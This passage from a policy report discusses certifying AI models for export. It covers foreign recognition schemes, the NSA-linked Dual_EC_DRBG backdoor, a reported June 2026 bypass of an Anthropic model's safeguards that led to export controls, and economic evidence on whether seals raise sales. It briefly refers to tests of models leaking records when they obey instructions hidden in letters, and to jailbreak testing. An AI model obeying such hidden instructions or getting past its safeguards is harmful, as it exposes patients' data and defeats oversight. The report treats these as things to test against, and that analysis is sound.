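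Of these examples, South Korea's scheme is the closest to certification in the sense used here. Its certificate is voluntary, and an independent body checks the product against written requirements. A law in force since January 2026 requires government agencies to give priority to verified or certified products when they buy "high-impact" AI. The law already creates demand for certificates, so Halvern would have good reason to want Korea to recognise an American one for these purchases. The Korean requirements cover how a company manages risk as well as the product, so an American test of leaks alone would probably get only partial credit, as Singapore's label does in Japan.

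China's registration is compulsory for services available to its public. The national standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which assessors sample 1,000. The model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably. The rules also cover discrimination and privacy, but the first category of prohibited content concerns politics, including anything that conflicts with "core socialist values". A hospital in Brazil that knew a model had passed would learn almost nothing about whether it obeys instructions hidden in referral letters. The Chinese academy's assessments are voluntary and closer to ordinary product certification, but they cover many separate standards, so a buyer would need to know which one a product had met.

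An international network of safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, runs the joint tests. Its members first ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in setup could change the results. In a second exercise, they tested two models in ten languages. In 2025 they moved on to testing agents, including for leaks of sensitive information. They also found that AI graders needed human checks, particularly in languages other than English.

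The network's results do not help a seller directly, because the institutes chose not to rank models. But these exercises are probably the best preparation for mutual recognition. Before Spain's authorities accept a leak rate that CAISI measured, they need to know that a Spanish laboratory would have measured about the same rate.

### The NIST standard with a suspected back door

Even with technical agreement, foreign buyers might not trust the certifier. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lost much trust over Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

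NIST published the method in 2006 as one of four in a standard that the NSA had helped to write. The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which the NSA supplied. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and does the following each time:

1. It computes *s* × *P* and takes the first coordinate of the result as its new secret, *t*.
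2. It computes *t* × *Q* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *e* × *Q*. From one output, that person can reconstruct *t* × *Q* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. Multiplying by *e* then gives

*e* × (*t* × *Q*) = *t* × *P*,

and the first coordinate of *t* × *P* is the generator's next secret. The person can predict every number that follows. Nobody else can tell from *P* and *Q* whether anyone knows *e*.

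Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG. No one has publicly proved that the NSA kept *e*. A former NSA research director later called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 "regrettable".

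The affair matters for certification because the laboratories had done their job. A company that wanted FIPS 140 validation for its Dual_EC_DRBG generator had to use the suspect points. The laboratory could correctly confirm that the product followed the standard, and NIST could issue an accurate certificate, even though the NSA might have been able to predict the product's random numbers.

American users were exposed too. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that unknown attackers had changed its firewall software. They had replaced Juniper's version of *Q* with their own, which let them decrypt traffic.

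Within days of the story becoming public, NIST advised everyone to stop using the method and reopened the standard for comment. In 2014 it removed the method from the draft revision. An outside panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST also published new rules that committed it to more openness in developing cryptographic standards.

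NIST followed that approach in its next major project. It asked for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers and received 82 submissions from 25 countries. Researchers around the world spent years attacking them in public and broke several. NIST published the first standards in 2024, and European researchers had helped design most of the winning methods. Many foreign companies and governments are now adopting the standards. NIST seems to have recovered much of its authority by making its choices easy to check, even though it kept its ties to the NSA.

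Foreign governments also continued to accept American security certificates. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* gives the American scheme's address as Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based, and countries have continued to join the arrangement. This suggests that an intelligence agency's involvement need not prevent formal recognition if other countries can examine the scheme. It doesn't prove that the countries joining trust the NSA, because a government can join to use German or Japanese certificates.

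The current AI tests would be harder to examine than Dual_EC_DRBG was. NIST had published that algorithm, so two outsiders could find its weakness within about a year, but the benchmark and threshold under the June executive order are secret. If someone at the NSA chose a poor test or set the threshold to favour a particular company, foreign researchers could not examine the test and point out the problem.

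### The June 2026 withdrawal

Ten days after President Trump signed that order, the government gave foreign buyers a different reason to worry. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

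The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon researchers reportedly found the method and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration of the method had uncovered only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. An administration official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). There is too little public evidence to tell who was right.

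The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI," as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. It remained unclear what Anthropic had changed.

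Testing had not prevented this, which is a problem for the health ministry. Before release, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards with Anthropic's staff, and no tester had found a general way around them. If Fable 5 had held a certificate like Merrow's, the certificate could have been accurate on June 12 and the product would still have become unavailable that evening.

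Foreign politicians noticed the loss of access more than the security dispute. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the American "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis.

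A commentary in IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the idea that Washington was targeting Europe. The models were equally unavailable to Americans, and officials may have chosen export controls because they had no better legal tool. This account of their motives is plausible, but it would not reassure a hospital much, because an accidental shutdown by a friendly government interrupts its nurses' work as badly as a deliberate one.

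The episode also exposes a conflict within the Commerce Department. One secretary oversees the office that promotes AI exports, the bureau that restricts them and the institute that would certify the models. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a lasting tension between promotion and control, and predicts that any American administration will use access to advanced AI as both a reward and a threat. A ministry might suspect that CAISI would pass a weak model to win a sale, or suspend a sound model's certificate to pressure the buyer's government.

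The withdrawal mildly eases the first suspicion, because a government that only wanted to sell American AI is unlikely to have pulled two of its best products from the market. But it did not publish its evidence, so buyers could not learn whether the models were unsafe, and a refusal is informative only if buyers know the reason for it.

A certificate should keep test results separate from government decisions about access. If the government blocked foreign access to Merrow for reasons unrelated to hidden instructions, the register should list Merrow as unavailable because of a government order and leave the test result unchanged unless new evidence contradicts it. Otherwise hospitals would come to suspect that any suspension was political.

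The ministry has to deal with the risk of losing access in other ways. It could require Halvern to give notice where the law allows, keep a second model ready, and practise switching between them. It could also choose Merrow Open, since no order could switch off a copy in its own data centre. That may matter more than any difference in leak rates to a hospital that fears dependence more than attack.

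Some buyers will prefer domestic suppliers even over certified foreign ones. According to Nolan, the European Commission's June proposals would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to about 10% of public cloud contracts and leave the other 90% open to all suppliers. An American seal would be nearly useless for contracts under that standard but could still influence the rest.

### Making the certifier easier to check

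The institute can address most of the distrust of the tests themselves. It should publish its methods, including how it builds attacks, sets up the model, counts failures and decides on a threshold, but it must keep the actual attacks secret while they are in use.

This kind of secrecy can be temporary. Before testing Merrow, the laboratory could publish a hash of the whole set of 3,000 attacks. When the certificate expires six months later, it could release the attacks. Outsiders could then check them against the hash to confirm that the laboratory had not swapped in easier ones after seeing the results, and judge how good the attacks were. The laboratory would need new attacks for each round, which would cost more, but it should be replacing old ones anyway.

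Foreign observers could look at the attacks sooner. An evaluator from Singapore's or Germany's institute might spend two weeks at the laboratory, as visitors do in a shadow certification, choose some of the attacks and watch the scoring. The observer would not need an American security clearance, since the tests for leaks need no classified information. Halvern would need the observer to sign a confidentiality agreement, which should still allow them to publish a disagreement with the verdict.

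Another option is a joint certificate that requires a second institute's signature. The earlier Bayesian example roughly shows its value. A ministry that began with 70% confidence in a model, and saw a 50% chance that the American institute passes every applicant, could be only 79% confident after a pass. With a joint certificate, we assume that one honest institute is enough to give the result of an honest test, and that the risks of each institute passing every applicant are independent. If the ministry sees a 10% chance that the second institute passes every applicant, its confidence after a joint pass rises to 90%. If it distrusts the second institute as much as the first, its confidence rises to 85%.

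Britain's AISI is technically one of the best partners for CAISI, and the two have already published joint findings on a Chinese model, but a government that distrusts American intelligence may distrust British intelligence for the same reasons. A signature on the seal from Singapore, Brazil or India could persuade that government more, even if the institute behind it had fewer staff and repeated only a tenth of CAISI's tests.

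France and Germany have an arrangement that might suit AI better than the full CCRA. Their cybersecurity agencies recognise each other's lighter certificates, which are based on fixed-time evaluations. In ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, they agree to keep the two schemes' assurance comparable and to maintain trust in each other's technical judgement through open discussion. Fixed-time evaluations are quick and have predictable costs, which matters for models that may be on sale for less than a year.

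Governments could also recognise a certificate's measurements but set their own pass thresholds. Merrow's certificate lists a leak rate of 0.4% beside the 1% threshold. Germany could accept that measurement and set its limit at 0.5%, and another country could choose 2%. They would not have to agree on how much risk a hospital should take, which is a political choice, and Halvern would still save the cost of repeating the tests.

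Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, with protection against capture by industry and a path toward mutual recognition with allies. The agency would also have emergency legal powers, so the government would not have to use export controls for every problem. A clear procedure would make American decisions more predictable for foreign buyers, but an agency that can order a model off the market would make some of them nervous.

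Under any of these arrangements, an order like the one in June could still interrupt the checks. The June order barred all foreign nationals, which would include an observer from Singapore and the staff of any partner institute that tests the model from abroad. The government could write an exception for certification partners into its export rules in advance. The partners could then keep testing during a dispute and tell their own governments whether the alleged flaw was real.

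The ministry would have the most independence with IFP's toolkits, because it would run the tests itself. Each "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit" would combine hardware for running models with software for standard tests, such as tests of resistance to jailbreaks. The ministry could add tests for its own laws. With protected hardware like the kind Schnabl and colleagues used, it could also test a closed model on its own premises without seeing the weights.

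With a toolkit, the ministry could also test what a foreign certificate leaves out. Merrow's does not cover Portuguese, for example, but the ministry could translate the attacks, hide them in Portuguese letters and measure the leak rate itself. The ministry would need a few capable engineers, which small countries may not have, but several ministries that share a language could pay for one team.

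The ministry might also distrust an American toolkit for testing American models. IFP wants CAISI to lead the toolkit's design and sees it as a way to export American standards, which is unlikely to reassure a government that already fears dependence. Open-source software would help, since the ministry's engineers could read the code and change the tests, but the ministry would still have to trust the maker of the hardware. IFP suggests an evaluation platform like Inspect, which Britain's AISI has released as open-source software.

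American sellers would be taking a risk, since the same toolkit could show that a Chinese or French model leaks fewer records than theirs. That risk would help make the offer persuasive, because a developer that doubts its own model has more to lose from letting customers test it. A seller's willingness to include a toolkit would therefore be a signal of the kind Spence described.

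## Measuring whether seals increase adoption and exports

A seal might not increase a model's sales, even if other governments recognise it. If Halvern wins more foreign contracts after getting Merrow 2 Clinical certified, the hospitals may have chosen it because of the certificate, or Halvern may be the kind of company that passes tests and would have won the contracts without one.

### Why certified sellers may do better anyway

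Comparing certified developers with uncertified ones can make a seal look effective when it isn't. Suppose 100 strong developers each win 30% of the foreign tenders they enter, and 100 weak ones each win 10%. Buyers ignore the seal, but 80 of the strong developers and 20 of the weak ones get it. The certified developers will then win 26% of their tenders on average and the uncertified ones 14%, so the seal will seem to nearly double a company's success rate. Exports can also lead to certification, because a company that has just found foreign customers may get a certificate to satisfy them.

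Studies of older certificates all have this problem. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance* reviews 28 quantitative studies, none of them a randomised trial. All 12 studies of sales reported an increase. Of the six that measured exports, four reported a gain, while studies of Peruvian asparagus firms and North American electronics firms found no significant effect. In one of the four that reported a gain, an environmental certificate made Ecuadorian firms more likely to start exporting but did not raise the amount they exported.

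The reviewers warn that journals may prefer positive results and that better firms may be more likely to seek certificates. One study in the review found that California companies that adopted a quality standard had been unusually productive beforehand.

Most of this evidence concerns ISO 9000, a family of international standards for how companies manage quality. An auditor checks a company's procedures rather than its products, so an ISO 9000 certificate is more like the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that AI developers already hold than a test of whether Merrow leaks patient records.

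### Quality certificates and trade between countries

*Information asymmetries as trade barriers* (Potoski and Prakash, 2009) studied 140 countries from 1994 to 2004 and found that those with more ISO 9000 certificates exported more. The gain came mainly in developing countries. This makes sense if the certificate works as a signal, since foreign buyers probably already trusted a German machine maker and knew much less about a Vietnamese one.

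Clougherty and Grajek (2012), in *International Standards and International Trade*, tried harder to separate cause from effect. They used data on 91 countries for 1995, 2000 and 2005, and a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. To this they added the number of ISO 9000 certificates per million people in the exporting country, *E*, and in the importing country, *M*:

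ln(exports) = *a* ln *E* + *b* ln *M* + *c* (ln *E* × ln *M*) + size, distance and other factors

Here *a* measures any advantage that certificates give a country's exporters. The sign of *b* depends on whether certificates in the buyer's country mainly help foreign sellers learn what customers want or mainly impose costs on them. If *c* is positive, the standard works partly as a common language and is more useful when both countries use it.

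Trade can also cause certification, so Clougherty and Grajek used ISO 14000, a certificate for environmental management, as an *instrument* for ISO 9000 adoption. They reasoned that countries with good certification bodies have more of both certificates, but that companies seek ISO 14000 mostly because of domestic rules. Exports should then have no influence on the part of ISO 9000 adoption that ISO 14000 adoption predicts.

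One study estimated that 10% more certificates per person raised exports by about 0.6% in nearly every country and by about 1.5% in the United States. But for roughly half of the countries, exports fell on average when their trading partners adopted the standard. Most of these countries were developing or formerly communist, and their firms had few certificates of their own.

The instrument works only if environmental certificates don't themselves affect exports, but the World Bank's review includes studies from Spain and Ecuador in which they helped firms export. Some of the gain that Clougherty and Grajek attribute to ISO 9000 may therefore come from environmental certificates. Their large figure for the United States also conflicts with Potoski and Prakash's finding that poorer exporters gain most.

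Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch (2018) asked in *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* whether it matters who accredits a certifier. They describe surgical instrument makers in Pakistan whose multinational customers doubted the local certifiers, so they kept monitoring the makers despite their ISO certificates. National accreditation bodies can address such doubts by joining an international arrangement whose members inspect one another and accept one another's certificates.

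Using trade data from 1999 to 2012, Blind and colleagues found that membership clearly strengthened the effect of certificates on trade among developing countries. It made no significant difference to trade among rich countries or to rich countries' exports to poorer ones. Halvern would be a rich country exporting to poorer ones, so the extra benefit of a recognised accreditor might be small. Its certificates might still help, since the study found that rich exporters also gained from ISO 9000.

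### Firms before and after certification

Data on individual firms allow a closer comparison. Javorcik and Sawada, in *The ISO 9000 Certification*, followed Slovenian firms between 1987 and 2006. They matched each certified firm with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two changed over time. They found that certification raised sales, exports and employment. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as location, but not of changes that coincided with certification. If a firm hired an export manager shortly before it was certified, for example, any export growth the manager brought about would be counted as an effect of certification.

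Wadho and Chaudhry (2025), in *Unlocking Global Markets*, estimated much larger effects in Pakistan. They surveyed fewer than 400 textile and clothing firms and estimated that an international certificate raised the chance of exporting by 44 percentage points and export volume nearly tenfold. Their instrument was the share of certified firms in the same district that were not competitors. But a district with many certified firms may also have better roads and more visiting buyers, which would help its exporters even without certificates.

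The tenfold figure is too large to carry over to AI. Some foreign clothing brands will not deal with an uncertified factory, so a certificate can open a market that was closed to it, but hospitals already buy uncertified AI models. Wadho and Chaudhry also found that certified firms made a wider range of products but not more sophisticated ones, so the certificate helped them enter markets without changing what kind of producer they were.

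### Gains from removing a second test

Some of the largest trade effects come from mutual recognition. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, compared trade in the affected industries before and after agreements on product standards among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. When two countries adopted the same standard, their imports from each other rose by about 32%. Exports from developing countries outside the agreement fell by about 16%, probably because the common standard was often stricter than the ones it replaced.

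Agreements between countries to recognise each other's tests had bigger effects. Those that non-member countries could also use raised trade between members by about 89% and more than doubled imports from non-members. Others had restrictive *rules of origin*, which limit the benefit to goods made in member countries. Under these, trade between members rose roughly tenfold, from a trivial starting level, while imports from non-members fell by 38%. Chen and Mattoo checked whether governments had chosen industries where trade was already growing fast, and found that governments tended to sign agreements where it was growing slowly.

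Governments that recognise each other's AI certificates would also have to decide whether to accept models developed outside member countries. If they refused, an Indian company that adapted Merrow Open for local hospitals could lose sales to its American competitors even if its version leaked less data.

Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha also found that mutual recognition increases trade more than common standards do, and traced the difference to the acceptance of foreign test results. In *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation*, Cernat (2022) puts the gain at 15% to 40% of export value, based on three studies. In a survey he cites of more than 8,000 European exporters, over 90% of reported certification problems came at least partly from procedures, such as having to ship samples abroad, rather than from an inability to meet the standard.

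These agreements help because the law in the importing country requires a test that the exporter would otherwise have to repeat. Emlinger and Guimbard (2024), in *VIP Pass to Markets*, found the same pattern with a certificate that French customs gives to reliable traders. The certificate speeds their goods through inspections, and it raised exports only to markets where the product faced requirements, such as health or technical rules, whose procedures it could shorten.

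Most foreign buyers of AI models don't face a mandatory independent test, so a seal would seldom save them from one. The gain of 15% to 40% is therefore a poor forecast for Merrow today. It would be more relevant if many countries required hospitals to buy independently tested models and accepted American test results.

### What buyers do when they see a label

Where no law requires a seal, it can increase adoption only by influencing what buyers choose. Researchers have tested this most often with consumers. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people in Britain to choose between hypothetical connected devices. A security label made people significantly more likely to choose a device, and participants valued security about as highly as extra functions.

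People often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues reduced this problem in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023) by giving 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants still paid significantly more for better security and privacy practices. They paid the largest premium for storing data without the user's identity and the smallest for stronger login checks, which many people find inconvenient. Buyers may undervalue a protection that security engineers consider essential.

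Evidence from real purchases is rarer, but some of it is good. In *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013), Koray Özpolat and colleagues analysed an experiment covering about 9,000 shopping sessions, in which an online shop showed a trust seal to randomly selected visitors. Those who saw the seal were more likely to complete a purchase. Because visitors were selected at random, the quality of the shop cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment was run by a company that sold seals, and the purchases were far simpler than a hospital contract.

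In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2015), Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site. A "top rated seller" badge increased demand, especially for sellers with short track records and in categories where few competitors had the badge. If AI buyers behave similarly, a seal would help an unknown developer more than OpenAI or Google, and would lose some of its value as more models earned it.

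A seal can also increase sales even if it is misleading. Edelman's study found that untrustworthy websites were especially likely to carry TRUSTe's privacy seal. Sites certified by a second scheme, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average. Visitors could not easily tell the two seals apart by looking at them, so evidence that a seal increases sales does not show that the seal is reliable.

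Experiments with AI labels give mixed results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label increased participants' trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, and they wanted labels most when the stakes were high. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but did increase it among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

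The second result fits the earlier argument that CAISI's signature will persuade some governments much more than others. Neither study observed actual purchases or tested professional buyers. A hospital's purchasing officer has a budget, auditors and a legal department, and may value a certificate mainly as protection against blame if something goes wrong.

### How widely foreigners use American and Chinese models

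Figures on the use of AI models differ widely because they measure different things. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counted visits to chatbot websites. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but by August American services had about 93%. These counts exclude people who download a model or use it through another company's app.

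China does much better among models that people download. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and American developers had just under 16%. One download could serve a student's experiment or a whole ministry, so even these figures are a weak measure of how much people use each model.

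OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, can measure use directly. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 13% of weekly text volume over the previous year and close to 30% in some weeks. According to press reports of OpenRouter's data, Chinese models processed about 4.1 trillion tokens in one week of February 2026, and American models processed 2.9 trillion. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who switch models easily, and many are American, so they do not represent foreign hospitals and banks.

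Adoption also varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and reported that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. American companies restrict or refuse service in Belarus and Russia, so an American certificate could hardly win those users back. African countries are a more realistic market for certified American models.

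### Did CAISI's reports reduce the use of Chinese models?

CAISI's critical reports on Chinese models offer an indirect test of whether government findings influence buyers. If they do, use of a model should fall after CAISI publishes evidence that attackers can easily hijack it. The first such report, on DeepSeek, appeared at the end of September 2025. Chinese models had a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic the following February than they had averaged over the previous year, so the report caused no obvious lasting decline.

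The CAISI report could still have slowed the growth of Chinese models. Several strong ones came out in those months, and without the report their share might have risen further. DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter fell, but the decline had begun by mid-2025, when competing open models improved. Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, had also restricted DeepSeek on official devices early in 2025, months before CAISI published anything.

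A better comparison would use Alibaba's Qwen models, which are Chinese and open-weight but were not the subject of any of CAISI's five reports. A researcher could compare weekly use of DeepSeek and Qwen in each country in the three months before and after the September report. If use of DeepSeek fell relative to Qwen immediately after the report, and fell most among customers who run agents, the finding about hijacking would be a plausible cause. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

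Some technically skilled buyers were not deterred. Two major AI coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated models from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to Just Security. Their developers may have judged the risks manageable in their products, or cared more about price and performance. An earlier American campaign to keep Chinese equipment out of 5G phone networks had mixed results abroad, according to GPPi, even though it involved much stronger diplomatic pressure than a technical report does.

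A weak response to warnings about Chinese models does not prove that buyers would ignore a positive certificate for Merrow, because a ministry that reads about a flaw in DeepSeek might switch to Qwen rather than to an American model.

### Whether buyers ask for government tests

No foreign procurement rule or published survey of AI buyers appears to list a CAISI evaluation as a reason to choose a model. South Korean law now gives preference to certified products in public purchases of high-impact AI. This is the closest thing to an official demand for a seal, but the law does not refer to American tests. Researchers could compare what Korean agencies bought before and after it took effect in January 2026, which may provide the first real evidence of whether seals increase adoption.

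A Just Security article predicts that such demand would grow gradually, with cloud companies and large businesses adopting testing standards for AI models first, followed by federal purchasers. Its example is SP 800-171, a NIST document on protecting sensitive government information, which began as guidance and later became a condition of defence contracts. If the prediction is right, American contracts would create the early demand, and foreign buyers might learn of the standard through their American suppliers.

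Cloud companies' marketing suggests that customers are not yet asking for model testing. Just Security found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model it hosts, and Microsoft later narrowed the claim. Companies would probably advertise more tests if they expected testing to attract customers.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the market fails to reward trustworthy AI because no one can verify which AI is trustworthy, and it proposes independent certification as the remedy. It cites a survey of 56 venture investors, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors might welcome a certificate, but the survey recorded their opinions, not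 whether they paid more for any company. The hospitals that buy these companies' products may also have different priorities.

A seal's effect will depend on how closely matched the competing models already are. If two models cost about the same and work equally well in Portuguese, a certificate could decide a Brazilian tender. The certificate is unlikely to matter if one model costs five times as much, works badly in Portuguese or cannot run inside the country, though a hospital that has just had a data leak might give it more weight.

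### A fair test of a future seal

To find out whether a seal works, the government could plan a study before it issues the first certificate. The number of companies that apply would be a poor measure. The 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program pleased officials, but GPPi notes that former Commerce officials had expected far more. The number of deals would not be much better because, as GPPi warns, Washington could take credit for sales that companies would have made anyway.

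A new laboratory will probably have more applicants than it can test at once, and the institute could use this to run a fair experiment. It would draw lots to decide which models go first. Suppose 24 models eventually pass, 12 in the first round and 12 a year later. During that year, the evaluators compare the two groups:

effect of the seal = change in win rate of the certified models − change in win rate of those still waiting

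If the certified models raise their win rate in foreign tenders from 20% to 29%, and the waiting ones raise theirs from 20% to 24%, the estimated effect is five percentage points. The four-point rise in the waiting group might come from a better economy or a new trade agreement, which would have helped the certified models too.

The evaluators should leave out models that fail in either round. If they compared the models that passed in the first round with every model still in the queue, only the waiting group would include bad models. The laboratory would also have to test the version a waiting developer sold during the year, not a newer one.

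For every foreign bid, developers would report the price, whether the bid reached the shortlist, how long the buyer's own security review took, whether the bid won, and whether the customer later renewed. The price matters because a certified developer might win by offering a discount. Renewals would show whether customers still wanted the product after using it. The evaluators should also track American models that never applied for certification, along with foreign competitors. If every tender a certified model wins would otherwise have gone to another American model, the seal has helped its developer without increasing exports.

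Sample size is the main obstacle. To detect a rise in the win rate from 20% to 30% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 290 bids in each group, and to detect a rise to 25% it needs about 1,090. If each of the 24 models enters 20 tenders, each group has only 240 bids. Bids by the same model also tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.05, the correction used earlier for related prompts reduces the 240 bids to the equivalent of about 123 independent ones. The study could then reliably detect only a rise from 20% to about 36% or more.

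In a second experiment, researchers could send about 600 purchasing officers in several countries the same realistic set of bids, but show only half of the officers a certificate for one of the models. This sample would be large enough to detect a ten-point change in the share who shortlist that model. Officers may behave differently when no money is at stake, so the result should only supplement the figures on real tenders. The researchers could also add Singapore's or Brazil's signature to some of the certificates to learn how many more officers accept them.

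The institute should publish its definition of failure before it issues the first certificate. A reasonable rule is that the seal has failed as an export tool if, after three years, the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect on exports lies below the increase needed to cover the scheme's cost. If the interval includes both zero and a useful gain, the study was too small to tell whether the seal worked. Even if sales rise, the seal should also count as a failure if certified products leak patient records in hospital use as often as comparable uncertified ones.

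### What a certificate would have to earn

The increase needed to cover the cost of a certificate depends on how much a developer sells. The figures in this example are invented, except for the earlier estimate of about $350,000 per test. Each certificate lasts six months, so Halvern pays about $700,000 a year for two tests. It spends another $300,000 on preparation, for a total of about $1 million. It enters 40 foreign tenders a year, each worth $2 million, and keeps 40% of the revenue after the costs of serving the customer.

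One extra percentage point on Halvern's win rate brings 0.4 more contracts a year, worth $800,000 in sales and $320,000 in profit before the cost of certification. The general formula is

break-even increase = *C* / (*N* × *V* × *m*),

where *C* is the yearly cost of certification, *N* the number of tenders, *V* the value of each contract and *m* the profit margin. For Halvern this gives 3.1 percentage points, so it would have to win about 23% of its tenders instead of 20%.

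| Case | Yearly cost | Profit from one extra point | Break-even increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvern, 40 tenders a year | $1 million | $320,000 | 3.1 points |
| Small developer, 8 tenders a year | $1 million | $64,000 | 15.6 points |
| Small developer, with public money paying for the tests | $300,000 | $64,000 | 4.7 points |
| Halvern, counting only the gain to the United States | $1.07 million | $160,000 | 6.7 points |

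The last row assumes that half of Halvern's extra contracts would otherwise have gone to other American companies. It also includes about $70,000 for the institute to repeat a tenth of the tests. A seal that raised the win rate by between 3.1 and 6.7 points could therefore be profitable for Halvern and still cost the country more than it earned in exports.

Small developers probably gain most from a seal but have the fewest contracts to spread its cost across. Cernat describes the same problem in ordinary trade, where the average small European exporter sells less than €1 million abroad each year and the average large one more than €25 million. A fee based on foreign sales would help. With a flat fee, the applicants would mostly be companies that buyers already trust.

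If Halvern also released new weights every three months and needed four full tests a year, its costs would rise to $1.7 million and the seal would have to add 5.3 points to its win rate to break even. A cheaper retest for small changes would therefore affect the commercial case as much as a moderate change in how buyers respond. The pilot with 24 models could not distinguish a gain of 3.1 points from no gain, since that would take about 2,700 independent bids in each group. It could detect a true gain of about 15.6 points or more, which is what an unsubsidised small developer would need to break even.
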